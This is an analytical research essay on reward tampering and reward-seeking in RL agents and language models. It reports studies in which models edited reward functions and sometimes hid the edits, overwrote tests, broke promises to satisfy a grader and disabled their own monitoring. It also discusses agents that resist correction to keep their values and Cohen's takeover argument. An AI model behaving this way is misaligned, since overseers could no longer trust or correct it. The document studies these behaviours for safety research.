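A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose, so it can value an action it has never taken. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans for maximum reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process leads towards such an agent. Turner suspects that whether a practical system optimizes reward depends on how much of its computation is search at the moment of choosing, and does not expect reward optimization from a tree search that uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

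Restricting the training method does not determine how the trained network chooses actions, though. Suppose a policy gradient trains a network to pull one of two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A network without memory keeps pulling the old lever until further training changes its weights. If the network also receives a record of its recent rewards, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and once trained it can do this with its weights frozen. The training method has no model of the levers, but the network now behaves as if it were tracking which one gives the reward. Planning to use a lever it has never seen is harder, but a richer network trained on more varied tasks could learn to do that too.

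### What reward does to a policy

Turner's other main argument does not depend on the theorems. It concerns reward optimizers, agents that reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and so "chisels" habits of thought into the agent, rather than specifying what the agent should want.

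Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later come to understand the button, but by then it has many habits of dealing with rubbish and none of acting for the sake of reward. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and that less rubbish would then reach the bin, so it leaves the button alone.

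This account assumes that the agent does not think about reward early on. In 2022 Turner compared the idea that a young agent would think about reward with the idea that it would think about making the wall blue because it was working in a blue room. A 2025 note concedes that pretraining changes this. In a later essay, Turner withdraws the argument that a system cannot learn to seek reward early because it does not yet know what reward is. A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas people grow attached to their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

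Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and then act it out. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer by itself. To refute this prediction, someone would have to publish a system that chooses reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations. The system would have to act on the reward signal itself, without having been instructed to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so.

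The later essay describes the hacks seen so far as almost purely "specification gaming", meaning unintended solutions to the task. That description fits hard-coded test answers better than it fits the LeetCode model, which tampered by replacing its test function. The tampering does not show that the model cared about reward, because it may only have learned that defining such a function is a good way to finish a coding problem.

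An agent can also tamper with its reward for reasons unrelated to wanting reward. In a comment Turner quotes, Quintin Pope suggests that an AI might take control of its reward button to stop people from changing its values. So even if Turner is right about what agents come to want, their builders cannot conclude that the button is safe from tampering.

### When reward and task come apart

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as much as it selects for reward itself. If the agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. This is his answer to the argument that training must produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward.

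The answer depends on a perfect match, which is rare in practice. A model trained on human ratings can often get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like than by just doing the task. Suppose the model initially takes the first approach with probability 1 in 10,000, and that approach earns 0.01 more reward per answer. With exact natural-gradient updates and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the odds of that approach by e^0.001, so it becomes the more common one after about 9,200 updates. Leaving some actions untried does not prevent this, because the model earns the extra reward on ordinary answers.

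Other parts of the training process can outweigh such a small advantage. With the penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model, and its constant c set to 0.1, an extra reward of 0.01 raises the odds at the optimum by a factor of e^0.1, or about 11%, however long training runs.

Varied training may also favour seeking reward. A habit that helps with only one of 100 equally common kinds of task can earn reward on about 1% of training steps, while a habit of working out what earns reward can help on all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this point about any single goal that applies in every context. *Physics of RL* studies the effect in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Turner raised the possibility in 2022, along with the reply that varied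 training also selects for agents that just do each of the rewarded activities. The model shows that the effect is possible, but not how diverse real training would have to be.

### Avoiding the button on purpose

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes gives incomplete exploration a larger role than Turner does. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids a situation because the reward there would change what it wants. To do this, the agent must understand itself and its situation well enough to foresee the change.

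Byrnes has in mind a future model-based agent that works roughly like the human brain. One learning process updates its beliefs about the world, and another updates its desires according to the reward it receives. Such an agent can believe that cigarettes are rewarding without wanting one.

A workshop robot that values only the work it gets done loses two steps of work by making a single trip to the button, which reduces its discounted total from 10 to 8.1. If it expects that one press would turn it into a robot that presses forever, the trip would reduce the total to 0. But it can avoid the button for this reason only if it controls its own exploration. An epsilon-greedy robot cannot, because its random actions don't depend on its preferences. A language model explores by sampling from its own policy, so in principle it could control its exploration.

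Whether this is good depends on what the agent wants at the time. The method that lets an agent protect the desires its builders intended from a flawed reward can also let an agent with bad desires avoid being corrected. Byrnes considers the wish to preserve one's desires a very strong default for capable agents, but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want.

The protection also has to take effect early enough. Further updates to an agent's desires tend to bring them closer to the reward function, including its errors. But if the updates stop early, the agent's desires depend on the order of its first experiences and may generalize poorly to new situations. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma.

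### Designs with and without an incentive to tamper

A capable planner's incentive to tamper with its reward function depends on whether tampering would increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. They draw diagrams of what influences what. If no path leads from the agent's actions through the reward function to the quantity it maximises, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with that function. The diagrams can prove only that an incentive is absent, because a path may exist and still have no effect.

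Their running example is a grid in which an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. At first the reward function wrongly rewards rocks. A user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also step on two tiles that reverse the rewards for rocks and for diamonds. The table shows how the best policy differs between five designs.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
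|---|---|
| Observed reward, including reward from a changed function | Makes both objects pay, then collects both |
| Reward by its present function, allowing for how later changes would affect its own choices | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Reward by its present function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| The intended reward, which it infers from what the user tells it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
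| Reward by the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Collects diamonds, once it has learned how the user makes corrections |

Only the standard design in the first row rewrites its reward function to gain more reward. The agent in the second row does not rewrite its function, but it resists correction when the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA naturally resemble this second agent, and that Q-learning resembles the agent in the third row, which leaves its function open to correction.

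The results for the second and third designs require the reward function to be private, so that it does not affect the environment. Otherwise an agent might alter its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also evaluate states of the world rather than its own later settings. For the second design, it must not carry information about how the environment works.

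In the workshop, a planner that judges its plans by its current rule of "1 for each unit of work" gives the button cycle a value of 0 and stays at its bench. Knowing more about the panel would not change that. But the result covers only the goal the designers set. Everitt and colleagues leave aside whether a trained network comes to pursue a different goal.

Michael Cohen also objects in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that an agent that cannot gain by changing its reward function may still gain by controlling what the function observes. For example, a robot rewarded when a camera recognises work could show the camera a film of work. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own remedy. Cohen considers that remedy unworkable in general because the agent would need a correct model of its environment from the start.

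### The argument that an advanced agent would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would interfere with its reward even if it had never done so before. Reward is meant to signal that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent has to work out what that is, and one hypothesis is that the goal is for the reward to be sent. No observation can refute this hypothesis, because every reward the agent has received fits it.

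The conclusion applies to agents that plan over the long term in an environment they have to learn about. Cohen's essay restates the six assumptions behind it:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, including where reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the physical process that delivers it, compared with the hypothesis that reward depends on the intended task.
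4. Experiments to tell these hypotheses apart are possible, and cheap under both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

The first four explain why the agent would investigate, and the last two why it would succeed against people trying to stop it.

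The workshop example shows how the third and fourth work together. As long as the robot only works, the hypotheses "reward is for work" and "reward is for a rising counter" predict the same rewards. Pressing the button once would show which is right. The Bayesian robot in an earlier section faced the same choice, and it needed only a 12% probability that the button gives reward to make the trip worthwhile. The agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to go to the button, so it does not need to find it by accident.

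Cohen also describes where the assumptions can fail. An agent that has only seen chess positions may well have a strong bias towards the theory that reward is for winning at chess, since a theory about the computer that runs the game is far more complicated. Agents that care only about the near future may decide the experiment is not worth running. The pessimistic agent from the section on untried actions does not satisfy the second assumption. Keeping an agent and its operator sealed in a room for each episode could make the fifth false. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept such limits unless they were specifically trying to avoid this problem.

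In reply to Turner, Cohen imagines an agent that is dropped into one new video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, the agent has to form theories about what produces reward, test them and act on the best one. Cohen concludes that an agent earning high reward across many unfamiliar settings must be deliberately trying to get it.

The example is good evidence that a capable agent will model where reward comes from, but it doesn't follow that the agent will want reward everywhere. Someone who avoids cigarettes may understand nicotine well. Similarly, the agent could treat the score as evidence of what counts as success in each game without wanting to rewrite the score. In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, Byrnes has a character called Pessimist express the opposite intuition. Pessimist says that if a machine gave you a cookie whenever a certain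 kind of cloud passed overhead, you would not start to love clouds. You would take the cookies straight from the machine at the first safe opportunity, even though you had never done it before. The disagreement is about whether training leaves an agent wanting the equivalent of the cookie or of the cloud, and neither example settles it.

### Three robots that have never pressed the button

Suppose three robots enter the workshop, and none of them has ever pressed its button.

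The tabular robot uses Q-learning, with starting estimates that favour working and going back. Its estimate for pressing the button is a starting value unrelated to what the button does, so it will first press the button only through exploration. Under the GLIE schedule ε = 0.5/n(s), the first press often takes more than a million visits to the workshop.

The planner maximises observed reward and has a correct model of the panel, perhaps because someone gave it the wiring diagram. It calculates Q* without trying any actions, so it walks on its first step and presses on its second. The model does not have to be exact, as long as the reward it predicts for pressing is high enough to beat steady work.

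The generalising robot learned by policy gradient in other workshops, where pressing buttons started machines and brought reward. Its policy uses the same scores for all buttons, and it learned to press them 95% of the time. If it wanders over to the panel with probability 5% per step, it first presses a button there after about 22 steps on average. If that training had taught it to press buttons only 5% of the time, the average would be 420 steps.

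The last column of the table assumes that someone disconnects the button before the robots arrive and corrects the planner's model.

| Robot | What decides whether it presses | First press | With the button disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | its exploration schedule | often none in a million visits | explores as before |
| Planner | the reward it predicts, and what it maximises | step 2 | stays at its bench |
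| Generalising | what similar buttons brought | about 22 steps on average | still presses at first |

None of the three robots has pressed the button before, but that fact helps predict only what the tabular robot will do. The planner's builders would have to find out what it predicts the button will do and what it is maximising. The generalising robot's builders would have to search its training for similar actions that brought reward. Of these two, only the planner presses because it expects reward. The generalising robot presses out of a habit that happens to apply to the panel, and it would press a disconnected button just as readily.

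A language model can resemble both the planner with the wiring diagram and the robot with a habit of pressing buttons. Pretraining on text about automated checkers and test files may let it predict what editing them would achieve, and shortcuts that earned reward on other tasks may have become habits. Removing the panel from the training environment would keep the tabular robot from ever learning the button's value, but the planner would still have its diagram and the other robot would still have its habit.

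## Testing whether trained models tamper in ways they never tried

A robot that has never pressed its reward button may still press it, because it predicts that doing so will bring reward or because pressing other buttons brought reward before. Experiments can test whether trained language models do the same. Tampering in an unfamiliar setting is weak evidence by itself, because the model may have practised the same trick in training or tampered just as often before training.

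### What a clean test needs

A clean test has four parts:

1. An action absent from training. The researchers hold back a way of tampering, and the model meets it only afterwards.
2. Evidence that it was absent. Leaving out one environment is not enough, because the model may have found the same trick in another.
3. A comparison with the model before training, on the same prompts and with enough samples to measure a low rate.
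4. A way to tell reward-seeking from learned habits, such as changing what brings reward while leaving everything else alone.

Showing that a model never tried tampering during training requires searching the whole training record, because a small sample can miss rare attempts. If a run has 320,000 responses and a random sample of 1,000 contains no tampering, the sample rules out only rates above about 0.3%, so the run could still contain about 960 attempts. A program can search every response for edits to the reward function, but it will miss kinds of tampering it wasn't written to recognise.

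Motives need a separate test because different motives can lead to the same action. In the workshop, the planner and the robot that presses buttons out of habit act differently only once the planner knows the button is disconnected.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a less reliable way to find its motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

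Pretraining text may describe reward tampering, so a language model may have been exposed to an action it never tried in later training. Comparing the trained model with its starting point partly controls for this, since both were pretrained on the same text. The comparison cannot show whether a model would tamper without that exposure. Testing this would require removing such text from pretraining, which none of the experiments below did.

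### From flattery to editing the reward function

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the first known case of a language model moving from milder ways of gaming its reward to tampering with it. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. An early environment rewarded the model for echoing the user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete.

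They then gave the model access to code they told it was its own training code. They had never trained it in this setting. Its only task was to report how far training had progressed. One file contained a reward function that always returned −10, and another contained a test that would fail if the function changed.

After training on the series of environments, the model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 137 in 100,000, and in seven of these it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so by the 3/n rule from the section on estimating hacks, its true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000.

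A rate of 0.14% is low, but the LeetCode model started at 0.09% and learned to hack in every run. If training had continued in the tampering environment, a run of 320,000 responses would have contained about 440 edits to the reward function at the initial rate, including about 70 that the model also tried to hide. Reinforcement could then have made these edits more common.

Training the model to stop flattering users made tampering much rarer, which suggests that the two behaviours share a cause, but it did not eliminate tampering. Adding harmlessness training made no significant difference.

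Readers of the published samples objected that many were benign. A function that always returns −10 cannot teach a model anything, so it looks like a bug. In many samples, the model said the function was broken, tried to fix it so that training could work, and told the user what it had done. One reader labelled 25 of the 48 samples in which the edited function returned a higher reward, and judged that 14 showed a bad motive and that six were fairly clearly malign and hid the edit from the user. If the other samples were similar, there were about 12 such cases, or about one in 2,800 trials.

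The researchers replied that the model should not have edited the reward function or its test, whatever its reasons, when the user had only asked for a number. They also added a note to the paper that the model's reasoning was sometimes malicious, sometimes benign and sometimes confused. In one sample, the model set its reward to 15, wrote nonsense for a while because any output would now score well, and then returned to the original task.

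The experiment satisfies the first and third parts of a clean test well, because the tampering setting was not in the training environments and the control sample was large. But it cannot distinguish whether the model tampered because it wanted reward, because it had a habit of altering files that get in its way, or because it was trying to fix broken code. The setting also favoured tampering, since the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. Anthropic makes no claim about how often models would tamper in realistic conditions.

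### Coding models that found their own hacks

In a 2026 experiment, two researchers trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in a wide range of hackable coding environments. They did not describe the hacks in the prompt or in synthetic documents. A curriculum that encouraged exploration helped the models find their first hacks fairly easily, and they went on to hack reliably.

GPT-OSS tampered in an especially wide variety of ways. It overwrote tests, read the expected outputs from files and returned them, and replaced the program that runs commands with one that always reports success. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. Kimi never wrote this, although it sometimes took several steps to reach the contents of the test files.

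The researchers then tested both models in environments that differed from those in training. The trained models attempted hacks much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often. One new environment tested whether a model would speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. GPT-OSS mostly used a different hack, working out the answers before the timing began and then reusing them. The models had also found this kind of hack in training, so GPT-OSS was probably applying something it had already learned. Researchers who don't search the training record can easily mistake an unexpected hack for one the model never tried in training.

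The models often missed available exploits. In a maze task, they could have found the reward function in the file system and worked out how to game it. They rarely looked there, but the few times they found the file, they used it successfully. In other tasks, they stopped after trying their first exploit, even when it failed because it relied on a wrong assumption about what earned reward. A small penalty for long responses during training may have discouraged further searching.

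The models showed almost no wider misalignment. On six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, both scored close to zero before and after training. The exception was a test of whether a model would disable its own monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed before and after training. The researchers also tried to produce misalignment by adding a prompt partway through training that condemned hacking in the strongest terms. Hacking fell briefly, then recovered, and misalignment scores barely changed.

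Both models developed wider misalignment in a separate test, when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples instead of using reinforcement learning. But the near-zero scores show that a model can learn to cheat at coding without becoming generally malicious. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of hacks and a mild preference for using them. They also acknowledge that almost all the environments involved software and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general drive.

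### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to identify a model's motive directly. When the grader and users prefer the same thing, a model that serves the grader behaves identically to one that serves users. The researchers therefore made a model believe that the two had different preferences and checked whose it followed.

The researchers started with coding style choices that have no right answer. For example, a Python program can build a list with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while the other learned the reverse. Each copy then wrote ordinary code from prompts that didn't mention these preferences.

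The measure is

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is the share of programs that use comprehensions among those written by the copy that believes the grader wants them, and R₂ is the same share for the other copy. A positive gap means the model tends to write what it believes the grader wants. The logarithm keeps the gap meaningful when a style is already very common or very rare.

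Describing two authorities with opposing wishes solved a problem with an earlier version, which described the wishes of only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using them. A model that adopts the grader's preference might similarly assume that users share it. Giving users the opposite preference in the documents rules out that explanation.

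The researchers validated the method on three models, each trained to please one authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the gaps always pointed to the authority the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, since its starting point already favoured the grader.

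They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. During the run, the average gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little, so better absorption of documents does not by itself explain the growth. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

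A related test used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these two goals. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. Its last column gives the odds of a broken promise in the first version divided by the odds in the second.

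| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about 87% of the time before reading the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It mostly kept its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which showed that its behaviour depended on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

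This is the strongest evidence here about motive. The preferences were invented, and the two copies learned opposite ones, so a habit of using one coding style cannot explain the gap. But none of the measured choices was reward tampering, because neither using double quotation marks to please a grader nor breaking a promise to finish a task changes the grading process.

The experiment also covers only one training run, with mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have made it a reward-seeker, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs in a usable way. Højmark and colleagues warn about the second problem because they had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times.

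They found clearer support in two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 by rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both models had learned to modify the test files. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models' tendency to favour the grader extended beyond the exploits they had practised.

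### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

The increase over o3's training run raises the question of why a preference for the grader would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework is meant to quantify arguments about these pressures that have so far been mostly qualitative. The researchers tested it across different training pipelines and models.

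A trait can spread without earning any reward of its own. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates how a trait's average level changes to how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose 1% of responses contain reasoning about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. If each response becomes more common in proportion to its reward, their share rises to about 1.2% after one round.

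The paper first demonstrates the effect in a tabular policy trained with GRPO. Reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, but a trait correlated with high quality became more common, and one correlated with poor quality became rarer. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking because it changes how often training reinforces each trait. Suppose that, relative to an honest attempt, a trick suited to one kind of task starts with a weight of 1 in 100, and a general strategy of working out what earns reward starts at 1 in a million. Each update that reinforces a strategy multiplies its weight by e^0.01. A run has 2,000 updates, split equally between the kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, but the general strategy gains from every update.

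| Kinds of task | Share of responses using the trick | Share using the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 99.8% |

With a single kind of task, the trick keeps its initial lead over the general strategy because training reinforces both equally. With ten kinds, each trick gains from only 200 updates, while the general strategy gains from all 2,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the boundary at which reward-seeking takes over is nearly a straight line when its starting probability and the diversity of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to take over.

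Real training may favour the general strategy less than this calculation suggests, because some tricks work almost everywhere. The program that GPT-OSS installed to report success on every command got past tests in many tasks. Training can reinforce a trick like this on nearly every update, just as it would reinforce reward-seeking. Counting environments can therefore overstate how varied a training run is.

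### A set of tricks or a general pursuit of reward

If training teaches only tricks, a model should hack in settings that resemble its training and miss chances to hack elsewhere. The two coding models mostly behaved this way. A model with a strong general drive for reward would have searched the maze's file system, since it had the skills to exploit what was there.

Tricks alone explain the o3 results less well, because no coding trick would make a model switch from loops to comprehensions when an invented document changes the grader's preference. The late checkpoint must have learned, at least for coding tasks, a more general way of using its beliefs to satisfy the grader.

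The two sets of results are compatible if a model acts on what it already believes the grader wants but makes little effort to find new ways of earning reward. In the workshop, a robot like this would press the button whenever it happened to be at the panel but would seldom walk there to look for one. The danger then depends largely on how visible the opportunity is. Longer or more varied training might also teach the robot to search.

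None of this meets Turner's standard for refuting the prediction about reward optimizers. A model would have to choose reward without doing the task, and the late o3 checkpoint still finished the task when it broke its promise.

A more decisive experiment would combine the methods. Researchers could train a model in hackable environments, search the whole training record to confirm that it never edited a reward function, and then give it a chance to edit one. They would test two copies, one that believes the edited function will determine its reward and one that believes a separate process will. A reward-seeking model should edit the function more often in the first case, while a habit of altering files or repairing broken ones should produce similar rates in both. For comparison, they would run the same test on the model as it was before this training.

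The main obstacle is the number of trials needed. If one copy tampered in 0.14% of trials, as in Anthropic's experiment, and the other copy tampered half as often, the researchers would need about 34,000 trials of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
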